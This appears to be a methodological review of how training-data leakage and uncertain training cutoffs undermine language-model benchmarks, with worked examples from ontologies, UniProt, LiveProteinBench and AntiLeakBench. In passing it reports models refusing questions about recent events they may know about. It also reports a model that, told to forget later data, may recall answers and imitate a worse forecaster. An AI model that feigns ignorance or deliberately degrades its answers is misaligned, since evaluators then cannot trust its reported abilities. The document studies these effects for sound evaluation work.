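Databases may not keep to their stated release schedules. Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions that updates in step with UniProt, gives the interval between releases as eight weeks. But UniProt's first release of 2026 came out on 28 January (UniProt, 2026) and its fourth came out forty weeks later, on 4 November, so the average gap was more than thirteen weeks. The Gene Ontology's releases are frequent but uneven. Gene Ontology announced two eight days apart in April 2024 and the next in July.

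Testers also can't estimate the rate of additions from the size of a knowledge base. The Gene Ontology had 38,560 terms in its March 2026 release, and Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), a notice about renamed files, gives 38,263 for June. It is shrinking because its editors remove more terms than they add. Between November 2022 and July 2025 they removed 4,173 terms, more than five for each one they added. Testers should instead count additions in the list of changes that comes with each release.

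A recent release may contain no new entries. The listed changes in ENVO's October 2025 release are all technical, such as the date repairs and an update to the quality-control software. For a model with a cutoff in late August 2025, that release is recent enough but may provide no usable terms.

### How a fixed test set expires

A test set that is clean for today's models stops being clean when developers train new models on later data. *Natural-Language-Guided Generator-Agnostic Shortlisting for Protein Binder Design* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. A protein binder is a protein that scientists design to attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Design software produces hundreds of candidates, but laboratories can test only a few. Lee and colleagues asked language models to write rules for ranking the candidates, then checked whether the top ten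 included designs that had worked in laboratory tests.

They checked when each set of laboratory results became public. All ten held-out targets passed for GPT-4o, which had a documented cutoff of 1 October 2023. For GPT-5.4, which had a cutoff of 31 August 2025, they kept only three.

| Targets | Results public | Used for GPT-4o | Used for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | October 2024 to October 2025 | yes | no |
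| Two peptide complexes | December 2024 | yes | no |
| Four targets from the BindCraft project | October 2025 | yes | no |
| Nipah virus protein | January 2026 | yes | yes |
| TREM2 | March 2026 | yes | yes |
| RBX1 | April 2026 | yes | yes |

Lee and colleagues required both the candidate designs and the results to be newer than the cutoff. For GPT-5.4, this excluded the four BindCraft targets, whose results were new enough but whose designs were not, and reduced the set from seven targets to three.

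They chose dates carefully for the most part. For a development dataset called BoltzGen, they used 27 October 2025, when the result files appeared online, although the paper came out four weeks later. For BindCraft, they used 6 October, when the website launched, although file timestamps were consistent with 1 October. They called the later date conservative, but in a leakage audit the earlier date is the conservative one, because a later date makes data look newer. The five-day difference didn't matter here because both dates fall after the two cutoffs.

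With only three targets, small differences in score mean little. The best GPT-5.4 method scored 0.519, where 1 is the best possible top ten, and a simple ranking by one structural measure scored 0.504. Each target counts for a third of the score, so this gap is equivalent to less than half of one extra working design on one target.

The shrinking set also makes it easy to compare models unfairly. The same method scored 0.584 with GPT-4o on all ten targets, and comparing GPT-5.4 against that score would make it look worse. On the three targets the models share, GPT-4o scored 0.497, slightly below GPT-5.4.

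DRAGON-AI's test sets no longer work as post-cutoff tests for the version of GPT-4o in this audit. The latest of the ten ontology releases dates from 24 August 2023, so all 490 terms are older than that model's cutoff. Toro and colleagues had warned that testing on post-cutoff terms would become less effective as developers update their models more often.

### What to do when entries run short

The right remedy depends on whether editors add entries too slowly or release them too rarely. If releases are too rare, the tester can use the current version in the public repository instead of waiting for the next release. At the illustrative rate of 2 terms a month, this would have raised ENVO's supply in late August 2023 from 33 terms to about 46. The tester should record the exact version, since the files change from day to day. Unreleased terms may contain more errors, because editors have not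 yet run their release checks, and their definitions may change before release.

Pooling several releases helps when each one adds only a few entries. For instance, if the Gene Ontology gains about 24 terms a month, a release one month after the last would supply only about half of a 50-term test set. The latest release normally contains all earlier additions, so the tester needs older releases mainly to see when each entry first appeared. The Gene Ontology archives its old releases, and wwPDB (2026) provides time-stamped copies of the PDB, so testers can check these dates.

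The pool should leave out entries that editors added and later removed, because the removal may mean the answer was wrong. The tester also has to watch for changes in what a knowledge base includes. UniProt (2025) announced a new procedure for choosing which organisms' protein sets to include, to take effect between its last release of 2025 and its first of 2026. The new procedure could therefore add an unreviewed protein to the later release even if its sequence had been public for years.

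Waiting for more terms works if the model stays the same, but not if the tester always wants to include the newest one. The cutoffs of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are 23 months apart. At 2 terms a month, ENVO would gain 46 terms in that time, which is nearly a full test set for GPT-4o, but none of them would be usable for GPT-5.4. If the newest model's cutoff is always about a year old, the supply of usable terms stays at about 24 however long the tester waits.

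A smaller test set is often the best choice when editors add entries slowly. In the example above, going from 50 entries to 30 lowers the interval's lower bound by about four points, and readers can see the added uncertainty in the published interval.

Older entries can still be useful if the tester reports their scores separately. A much higher score on them would suggest leakage, although only a large difference can be detected with small groups. With 17 older terms and 33 newer ones, and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 29 points. For ENVO in 2023, the best design was probably to base the main score on the post-cutoff terms, add any newer ones from the repository, and report the score on the 2021 terms in a separate row.

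Dropping a knowledge base makes sense when few clean entries remain, but it narrows the study's scope. Toro and colleagues included ENVO and FoodOn partly to represent subjects outside biology, and without ENVO, only FoodOn would have done so.

### Comparing knowledge bases with different windows

Scores from different knowledge bases are hard to compare when the entries come from different periods, even if every set has 50 clean entries. In DRAGON-AI, the Mondo disease terms span four months and the ENVO terms span 21. Terms added over four months may come mostly from one editing project, while those added over a longer period come from several. The sets also differ in how close their dates are to each model's training cutoff, so leakage may raise one score and not another. If a model does better on ENVO than on Mondo, the cause could be the subject, the batch of terms or the dates.

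One solution is to use only entries from a period that all the knowledge bases share. DRAGON-AI's test sets have no such period, because ENVO's release came out in February 2023 and Mondo's oldest test term dates from April. Without ENVO, the other nine test sets overlap only from 1 April to 3 May 2023, when the FoodOn release came out. Few ontologies would have 50 new terms in a month.

A more practical solution is to measure the gap between systems within each knowledge base, then compare the gaps. On "is a" links, for example, a tester could subtract the logical reasoner's score from GPT-4's on the same terms, separately for each ontology. Terms that are easy for both systems would then affect the result less. The subtraction doesn't remove leakage, which can raise GPT-4's score but not the reasoner's, so each set of terms still needs its own date check.

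## How uncertain training cutoffs weaken a date split

A date split compares or selects entries by whether they appeared before or after a model's training cutoff. The selection formula for a new-entry test set uses one known cutoff date per model. But a model's coverage of recent text often declines gradually over months, and developers publish different dates for different things, or no date at all.

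### What a stated cutoff leaves out

Developers use "cutoff" to mean either the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable or the date of its newest training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic lists February 2025 as the reliable-knowledge date and July 2025 as the training-data date. *FinCutBench* (2026) also found that this model's financial knowledge runs out in February 2025. A tester who relied on the February date would accept entries from March to July 2025, which may be in the training data, so the tester needs the later date to prevent leakage.

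A model's training sources can also end at different times. The open model OLMo combined a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 with web crawls that ran to June 2023. OpenAI discloses that it collected some of the training data for its Astra model no later than 6 August 2026, but that doesn't establish when the rest of the data ends.

Many models have no clear training cutoff on which to base a date split. *FinCutBench* found no explicit cutoff for the four Qwen models it tested. For DeepSeek V4.1, it found only a May 2025 date for some materials and a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* confirmed 21 cutoffs from developers' documentation, took nine from community lists, estimated another 17, and could not determine 13. Even an official date is a developer's statement about its own training data,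 as *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out, and outsiders have not verified it.

### Estimating a cutoff from perplexity

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate a model's cutoff without seeing its training data. The paper distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and news.

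Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every token 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity tends to be low on text that resembles the training data. The procedure for Wikipedia was:

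1. Take the 5,000 most edited articles and collect a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

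The topics stay the same from month to month, so the differences come mainly from edits.

Three models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023.

Cheng and colleagues traced mismatches between a model's stated training cutoff and the dates of its training data partly to old text in new web crawls. Crawls pick up a lot of this text because copies of old Wikipedia articles stay online at other addresses. A 2023 crawl can include article versions from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023.

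The other cause is that software for removing duplicate documents misses copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. The data therefore contains many copies of old versions, but usually only one of the official recent version. The Pile avoided this problem because its builders deliberately repeated their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

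The method needs a model's token probabilities, so it suits open models best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies it to five more. The estimates stayed consistent with as few as 100 articles but became erratic with 50. A tester could try the method on archived releases of an ontology, using terms whose definitions editors have revised. Definitions are much shorter than 512 tokens, though, so the results would probably be noisier.

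An early effective cutoff can mislead a tester. RedPajama's knowledge of Wikipedia resembles the 2019 version, but its training data includes articles from 2023. If a tester used mid-2019 as the threshold, facts from 2021 would look new even though the model had probably read them. The effective cutoff is useful for judging how outdated a model's answers may be, but a leakage test has to base its threshold on the newest text in the training data, even if there was little of it.

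### Estimating a cutoff from news questions

Testers can also estimate a cutoff by asking a model about dated events, which works even for closed models. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke, such as the date of an actor's death. That gives about seven questions a week.

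A version of DeepSeek-V3, which had drafted the questions, also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The PELT algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for points where the average changed sharply. Pęzik and colleagues also counted refusals, because a model may refuse to discuss recent events even when its training data covered them.

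Their results for some of the 35 models were:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
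| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | none given | October 2023 | July 2024 |

A model's own answer is clearly a poor guide. GPT-OSS-120B was almost three years away from its developer's date.

Developers gave a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. The last measured drop in scores came before that date for 17, in the same month for three, and after it for three. An early drop does not mean the training data ended early. Google states the same cutoff for both Gemma models, but the smaller one's scores fell four months sooner, probably because it retains less of its training data. GPT-OSS-120B still averaged 0.19 out of 2 after its drop, which may reflect some real knowledge as well as guesses.

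Drops that come after the stated cutoff are the dangerous ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second drop came seven months after its stated cutoff, so the model apparently knew about some events from those months. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) write in *The Memorization Problem* that there is no evidence that training on human feedback extends what a model knows. The GPT-3.5 result suggests that some form of later training can, although it could also mean that the stated cutoff was wrong from the start.

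For DRAGON-AI, it would have mattered only for the Environment Ontology (ENVO) if the training data had run seven months past the cutoff. At an illustrative rate of two new terms a month, moving the cutoff to April 2022 would leave about 20 usable terms in ENVO's February 2023 release instead of 33.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023 marks the end of an early training stage. But twelve of the models, from nine developers, have their first drop in that same month. Nine developers are unlikely to have finished a training stage at the same time. A better explanation is something common to all the models, such as harder questions from that month onwards or less web text about later events.

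Refusals in a news quiz can also hide a model's knowledge of recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after its last drop in accuracy. A request to define a cell type mentions no date and may not trigger a refusal, so a model could use knowledge in an ontology test that the quiz did not reveal.

### Do scores before and after a cutoff reveal leakage?

If a model has memorized old test answers, its score should fall on questions from after its cutoff. Researchers have used this drop as evidence of leakage in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that the drop can appear or disappear depending on how testers write the questions.

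The study used 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted from May 2023 to June 2025. The language model o4-mini turned theorems from some of them into 1,643 questions, each with a single correct answer that takes at least five steps to reach. Eight models from four developers, with training cutoffs ranging from October 2023 to January 2025, then answered the questions.

On average, the models scored 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. All eight models improved in physics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 33.3% to 39.2%. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent even though the models answered the same questions.

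Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source. They removed five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract and asked models to restore them. Here, most scores fell after the cutoff:

| Papers | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own collection | o4-mini | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| Their own collection | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
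| Their own collection | Llama 4 Scout | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |
| An earlier mathematics benchmark | GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| An earlier mathematics benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
| An earlier mathematics benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |

The top three rows are weak evidence because they are based on 400 papers (2,000 blanks). If half the blanks came from each side of the cutoff, the margin of error on the change would be about 4 points. The drops in the lower rows are larger and more consistent.

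The clearest comparison uses LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a marked drop. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the clear drop disappeared on the rewritten versions.

Results were more mixed for multiple-choice questions about news events. Rewriting the questions but keeping the answer options reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from 2.7 points to 0.6 and turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 into a gain of 2.8. But GPT-4o mini still dropped by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 before the rewriting.

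Zhang and colleagues think rewriting prevents recall because the new question looks so different from the paper that a model can't connect the two, even if it has read the paper. If they are right, a flat score means the model is working out the answers, and rewriting is a partial safeguard against leakage.

To test this, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer. They chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2 7B, and ranked them by influence among 10,000 training documents. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for rewritten questions.

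This only partly supports the recall explanation. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of an abstract, so some of its high ranking may reflect shared wording. Also, 17.5% is far above the 0.01% expected by chance. Rewriting seems to weaken the link to the source without removing it.

The drop may instead depend on question format and have little to do with leakage. Fill-in-the-blank questions reward familiarity with a field's current vocabulary. That vocabulary keeps changing after the cutoff, so a model could do worse on later abstracts even if it had never seen the earlier ones. Multi-step derivations rely more on mathematics that changes slowly. If this explanation is right, scores can drop without leakage and stay flat despite it.

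The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Zhang and colleagues warn that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

In ontology tests, the tester hides a field and asks the model to restore it. This makes them closer to the fill-in-the-blank questions, so recall is a serious risk. A comparison of old and new terms may also be more sensitive for definitions, whose exact wording the model can recall, than for relationships.

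### Separating recall from changes in difficulty

The size of the drop combines recall with any change in difficulty. If a model recalls a share *r* of the old entries, and infers the rest at a rate of *p*₁ for old entries and *p*₂ for new ones, then

drop = *r* × (1 − *p*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Suppose a model recalls 10% of the old answers and infers 30% of the rest, so it scores 37%. If the new questions are slightly easier and it infers 37% of them, its score doesn't drop, despite the leakage. Something similar may have happened in the physics results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results, which would make the questions easier.

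A tester can correct for changes in difficulty by using two models with different cutoffs. Only the newer model could have seen entries from between the two cutoffs, and neither could have seen later entries. Suppose the newer model leads by 12 points on the entries from between the cutoffs but by only 7 on the later ones. If its general advantage is the same in both periods, recall accounts for the extra 5 points. A reliable estimate takes a lot of data. With 500 entries in each period and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 9 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions.

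A gradual trend is also hard to interpret. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 322 programming problems in which a program must ask for hidden information over several rounds. For each year, they averaged a model's scores on all problems released in that year or later. They saw no sharp change for any of six models and concluded only that no single date seems to drive the scores.

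Their overlapping averages would blur a sharp change. For example, if 60 of 300 problems come from a leaked year with a success rate of 70%, and the rest have a rate of 50%, the average is 54%. Without the leaked year it would be 50%, so a 20-point effect looks like a 4-point one. Separate scores for each year, compared with each model's own cutoff, would be more informative.

### Asking a model to complete the text

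A completion probe gives a model the start of a text and checks how closely its continuation matches the original. The biomedical summarisation study measured this overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The overlap was equally low, about 13.5%, for abstracts from before and after the cutoff.

The abstracts from after the cutoff provide a baseline for how much overlap arises without memorization. The averages rule out widespread copying, but not a few memorized abstracts. Among 300 abstracts, a single perfect completion would raise the average by only 0.3 points. A tester should therefore also look at the highest individual scores.

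The same probe would work for an ontology. A tester could give the model a term's identifier and name, in the layout of the ontology's own file, and see whether it continues with the definition. A word-for-word match would be strong evidence of leakage, but a failure would be weaker evidence that the definition had not leaked, because another prompt might succeed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the memorization a probe finds as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

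A related approach checks whether a model's accuracy depends on memorization. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) develops a statistical test of this for forecasts. A simple version for an ontology would compare the model's scores on terms whose definitions it can partly reproduce with its scores on the other terms.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

When new entries are scarce, a tester may use old ones and tell the model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* by giving three models an artificial cutoff and counting how often their answers changed accordingly.

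| What the model had to ignore | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | who is president of the United States | about 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | "TikTok" as a video platform | about 70.0% |
| An event that affected the answer | the pandemic, when predicting the year of the Tokyo Olympics | about 19.2% |

In the Olympics example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should answer 2020, the year originally planned. An answer of 2021 would show that it was still using information about the postponement. Models trained to reason at length did better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

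Better prompts help but don't solve the problem. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had a model restate its artificial cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. This raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5% on 900 historical events that the model could date correctly.

Models are also more likely to reveal knowledge of an event that comes soon after the artificial cutoff. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models for the dates of unexpected events after the cutoff. When GPT-4o was told only to suppose that it was a week before the event, it gave the correct date 67.3% of the time, compared with 12.1% when it was told to suppose that it was a year before. An explicit instruction to use no later information lowered these figures to 38.0% and 3.5%.

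Such an instruction can also make the answers worse. In a stock-price task, it cut GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the model avoided the true price by giving much worse forecasts. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that instructing a model to ignore information after a given date can have no effect. They asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after. Past its real cutoff of October 2023, its accuracy was 40%, though this figure is imprecise because it covers only a few quarters. The similar accuracy before and after 2010 gives no sign that the model followed the instruction.

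Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that even if the score had fallen after 2010, it wouldn't show how well the model would have done without its later knowledge. The model might have set that knowledge aside, or it might have remembered the answers and imitated a worse forecaster, and both would produce the same output. The same problem applies to an ontology test in which a model is told to forget a term. They recommend testing on data from after the real cutoff, or using models trained only on text from before a chosen date.

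### Choosing a safety margin

A tester should start from the latest cutoff date that any evidence supports. The tester should use the developer's training-data date rather than its reliable-knowledge date, and move the threshold later if the model's answers reflect later events. A drop in measured performance before the threshold is not a reason to move it earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this rule gives July 2025, five months after the reliable-knowledge date.

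The safest cutoff date to use is the release date of the exact model version. An open model's downloadable files do not change, so its training data cannot be newer than its release date. This limit is less certain for a model available only through a company's servers, because the company can update it. A tester should use a version that the company promises not to change, and record that version and the date of the test.

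The release date is the sensible default for a model with no stated training cutoff. DeepSeek V3.1 was released on 21 August 2025, more than a year after the measured drop in its scores in July 2024. The scores alone would suggest the earlier date as the threshold, but they don't guarantee that the training data ended there.

This rule would have been very strict for DRAGON-AI, because Toro and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and all ten of their test sets contain terms from before that month. Their margin of almost fourteen months was probably still long enough for the GPT models, since it is twice the overrun that Pęzik and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But choosing that margin required a judgement about likely training data, which a release-date margin would not have required.

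The cost of a long margin depends on how fast the knowledge base grows. Suppose a developer releases a model 12 months after its stated cutoff, and the latest release of the knowledge base comes 20 months after that cutoff. At the illustrative rates of 24 new terms a month for the Gene Ontology and 2 for ENVO, the choices for a model that scores 50% are:

| Margin | Gene Ontology terms | Margin of error | ENVO terms | Margin of error |
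|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 4 points | 40 | 15 points |
| 6 months | 336 | 5 points | 28 | 19 points |
| 12 months (model's release) | 192 | 7 points | 16 | 25 points |

If the model recalls 10% of the terms from those 12 months and infers half of the rest, using no margin raises its score by about 3 points. For the Gene Ontology, the full margin removes that bias but adds about 3 points of random error. The full margin is still the better choice because readers can see the random error but not the bias.

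For ENVO, the full margin leaves too few terms for a useful score. The tester could use a six-month margin for the main score and report terms from the doubtful months in a separate row, along with the result under the full margin. Similar scores across the rows would be reassuring but would not prove that the doubtful months are free of leakage, especially with so few terms.

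## Entries that are new to the database but were public earlier

Curators mostly record findings already published in a paper, a data deposit or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). Curation lag is the time between that first publication and when the entry is added to the database. If a model's training cutoff falls within this lag, the entry's content was public before the cutoff even though the entry was added after it. A tester who selects entries by the date they were added will then count old content as new.

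### How long content is public before it becomes an entry

Suppose a laboratory discovers a type of cell. Its path into the Cell Ontology might look like this invented example:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | The laboratory posts a preprint that names and describes the cell |
| 12 November 2024 | A journal publishes the paper |
| 20 February 2025 | A researcher requests a term on GitHub, with a draft definition |
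| 3 March 2025 | An editor adds the term to the public repository |
| 26 March 2025 | The term appears in a release |

For a model whose training data ends on 31 December 2024, the preprint was online for almost ten months before the cutoff, even though the term looks new by any of the last three dates.

New definitions cite their sources, so a tester can use release notes to measure the lag between a source's publication and the new entry's release. The eight new terms in the Cell Ontology's March 2026 release cite papers from 2012 to 2025. The shortest lag was at least 12 weeks, and the longest was more than 13 years.

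General knowledge bases lag too. Wu and colleagues note that updates to Wikidata commonly follow updates to Wikipedia. YAGO 4.5, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata released in 2023, also shows an indirect sign of lag. In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) counted its dated facts and found a peak of about 100,000 for 2013, followed by a steady decline. They guessed that 2022 was the latest year with reasonably complete data. Contributors may still have been filling in the later years, but filtering could also have contributed to the decline. Amalvy and Huang dropped anything with only one link to the rest of the data, which probably removes recent additions more often than old ones.

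The tester has to subtract curation lag from the usable period, as with a safety margin. If curators add entries at a steady rate for *W* months after the cutoff, and each entry's content was public *ℓ* months before the entry was added, the share of entries whose content first became public after the cutoff is 1 − *ℓ*/*W*, or zero if the lag is longer than the period.

| Curation lag | 6 months of entries | 12 months | 24 months |
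|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 9 months | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| 18 months | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Tests of recent models usually have to rely on short periods, where even a moderate lag can leave nothing usable.

### LiveProteinBench

In *LiveProteinBench*, Rong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models on proteins they describe as first released after 1 January 2025. They took the proteins from UniProt and used only annotations backed by experiments. Each question gives the protein's amino-acid sequence and four possible answers. Some models also received pictures of the protein's structure from six sides.

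In one question, the options are four chemical reactions, and the model has to choose the one that the protein catalyses. The benchmark has 1,797 questions in 12 tasks. These are the scores of the best model, GPT-5, and the best open model, Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction catalysed | 200 | 79.5% | 35.0% |
| EC number (a code for the reaction) | 200 | 24.0% | 31.0% |
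| Molecular function | 195 | 75.9% | 35.4% |
| Biological process | 193 | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Pathway | 200 | 30.5% | 13.0% |
| Active site | 146 | 84.9% | 71.2% |
| Cofactor (a helper molecule or metal) | 186 | 57.5% | 34.4% |
| Position of a known sequence pattern | 52 | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Whether the protein spans a membrane | 134 | 75.4% | 68.7% |
| Location in the cell | 196 | 74.0% | 55.6% |
| Best pH | 54 | 46.3% | 37.0% |
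| Temperature range of the organism | 41 | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| All | 1,797 | 60.7% | 40.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o3 came second with 56.5%, and three models built specially for biology scored between 23.0% and 31.8%.

Rong and colleagues claim that their date rule prevents contamination. They enforced it by comparing each database entry's creation date with the dates of its associated publications. But at least one protein in the benchmark is much older than the rule suggests.

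A case study in the paper names the protein by its UniProt code, Q8U3G4. Expasy lists that code under an enzyme that modifies a transfer RNA, one of the molecules a cell uses to build proteins. The enzyme comes from *Pyrococcus furiosus*, a microbe that lives in very hot water. Its history can be partly reconstructed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | The journal *Genetics* publishes a paper that UniProt cites for the microbe's genome sequence |
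| 25 October 2002 | UniProt creates an entry with a similar code, Q8U3L4 |
| 4 November 2010 | HAMAP (2010), a system for annotating proteins automatically, creates a rule for this enzyme family |
| After 1 January 2025 | The protein meets the benchmark's date rule |

The 2002 date belongs to a neighbouring entry, but UniProt tended to assign codes in blocks, so Q8U3G4 probably dates from about the same time. The protein may have entered UniProt's reviewed section or gained its first experimental annotation in 2025. The check against publication dates can't have covered every paper on the protein, because the genome paper would have failed it.

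The answer was probably public too. The HAMAP rule assigns this family the function of modifying transfer RNA, and it covers archaea, the group to which *Pyrococcus* belongs. Software could therefore have attached the correct function to this protein years before an experiment confirmed it. (The rule's text was last updated in July 2026, so its current wording may be newer than the rule.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the correct reaction for this protein when it saw only the sequence. The model may have recalled the answer, but it could also have inferred it from the protein's similarity to others. One protein can't show how common the problem is. Rong and colleagues could measure this by looking up every test sequence in UniParc, UniProt's archive of known sequences, and counting those that were public before 2025.

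### Later models and the LiveProteinBench date

The date rule also depends on the models' training cutoffs, which Rong and colleagues don't list. They say in their introduction that 1 January 2025 is after the cutoffs of most leading models, but in their conclusion they say this of all mainstream ones.

Even if the conclusion was right in December 2025, it no longer holds. The benchmark can contain at most about a year of proteins, and GPT-5.4's cutoff of 31 August 2025 rules out the first eight months. Rong and colleagues planned for this with software that regularly scans UniProt for new proteins. But if the software applies the same date rule, it will also keep adding proteins with older content.

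The questions can also leak. Rong and colleagues released their data on GitHub, and someone uploaded a dataset named *LiveProteinBench* to Hugging Face in about May 2026, according to its page there. A model trained after either release could have seen the questions with their answers.

### Comparing new proteins with proteins from 2020

To measure leakage, Rong and colleagues ran five models on proteins that became public in 2020, which they assumed were in every model's training data. They compared results on five of the 12 tasks: EC number, pathway, membrane, pH and temperature.

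| Model | 2020 proteins | 2025 proteins | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 38.5% | 28.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.0% | 36.4% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9% | 35.0% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.1% | 35.3% | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 32.6% | 14.3 |

If both sets were equally hard and the 2025 set had no leakage, GPT-5 would have recalled about 46% of the 2020 answers (28.3 / 61.5). But the loss of recall is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a model that can't recall an answer should still do at least as well as guessing, and some models did worse than that on the new proteins. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right pathway for only 32 of 200 proteins and DeepSeek-R1 for only 17, while guessing would get about 50 right.

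Step-by-step reasoning also lowered some pathway scores. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 25.5% to 15.0%. These questions may steer models towards a particular wrong option.

The results for EC numbers are just as odd, and they account for nearly half of GPT-5's drop. GPT-5 picked the right reaction 79.5% of the time but the right EC number for a reaction only 24% of the time. Curators may have used recently issued EC numbers that were not in the model's training data, or the questions may contain errors. Either way, the drop is poor evidence of how many old answers the model had memorized.

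Rong and colleagues say they chose the five tasks on which models did worst. That is wrong for the membrane task, on which four of the five models did best. The choice also leaves out active sites, reactions and molecular functions, where GPT-5 scored between 76% and 85%. Old papers and automatic annotations could have raised those scores, so the comparison matters most for those tasks.

### AntiLeakBench and facts that change

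Wu and colleagues, who built the benchmark AntiLeakBench, argue that using new text isn't enough to prevent leakage, because a newly posted exam question may repeat old material. The same objection applies to a new database entry based on an old paper. AntiLeakBench uses Wikidata facts that changed after the model's training cutoff, such as Messi's move to Inter Miami. It pairs each new fact with a Wikipedia article that was revised after the change and whose summary mentions both the fact's subject and its object. It then inserts the subject into a question template, such as one asking which sports team a person belongs to, and gives the model the question and the article. The published version uses a copy of Wikidata from 5 August 2024.

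In the multiple-choice version, the options are the current answer, the outdated one, an unrelated one and "Unknown". Harder versions add three, five or seven unrelated articles, or link several facts. Three graduate students checked 200 of the questions and judged about 97% of the answers correct.

Wu and colleagues tested five older models on facts from 2022 and seven newer ones on facts from May 2023 to July 2024. Most did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. Vicuna 7B's performance began to decline near its cutoff of September 2022, and GPT-4o mini's was stable until October 2023 and then declined.

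The size of the drop is uncertain. The newer period has 819 single-fact questions in five three-month intervals, or about 164 per interval. Mistral-Nemo's score on the multiple-choice version fell by 5.5 points. If the two scores being compared each come from one interval, the margin of error on the drop is about 7 points, so chance could explain it. The shared decline across models is better evidence of a real drop, although the models in each group answered the same questions, so their results are not independent.

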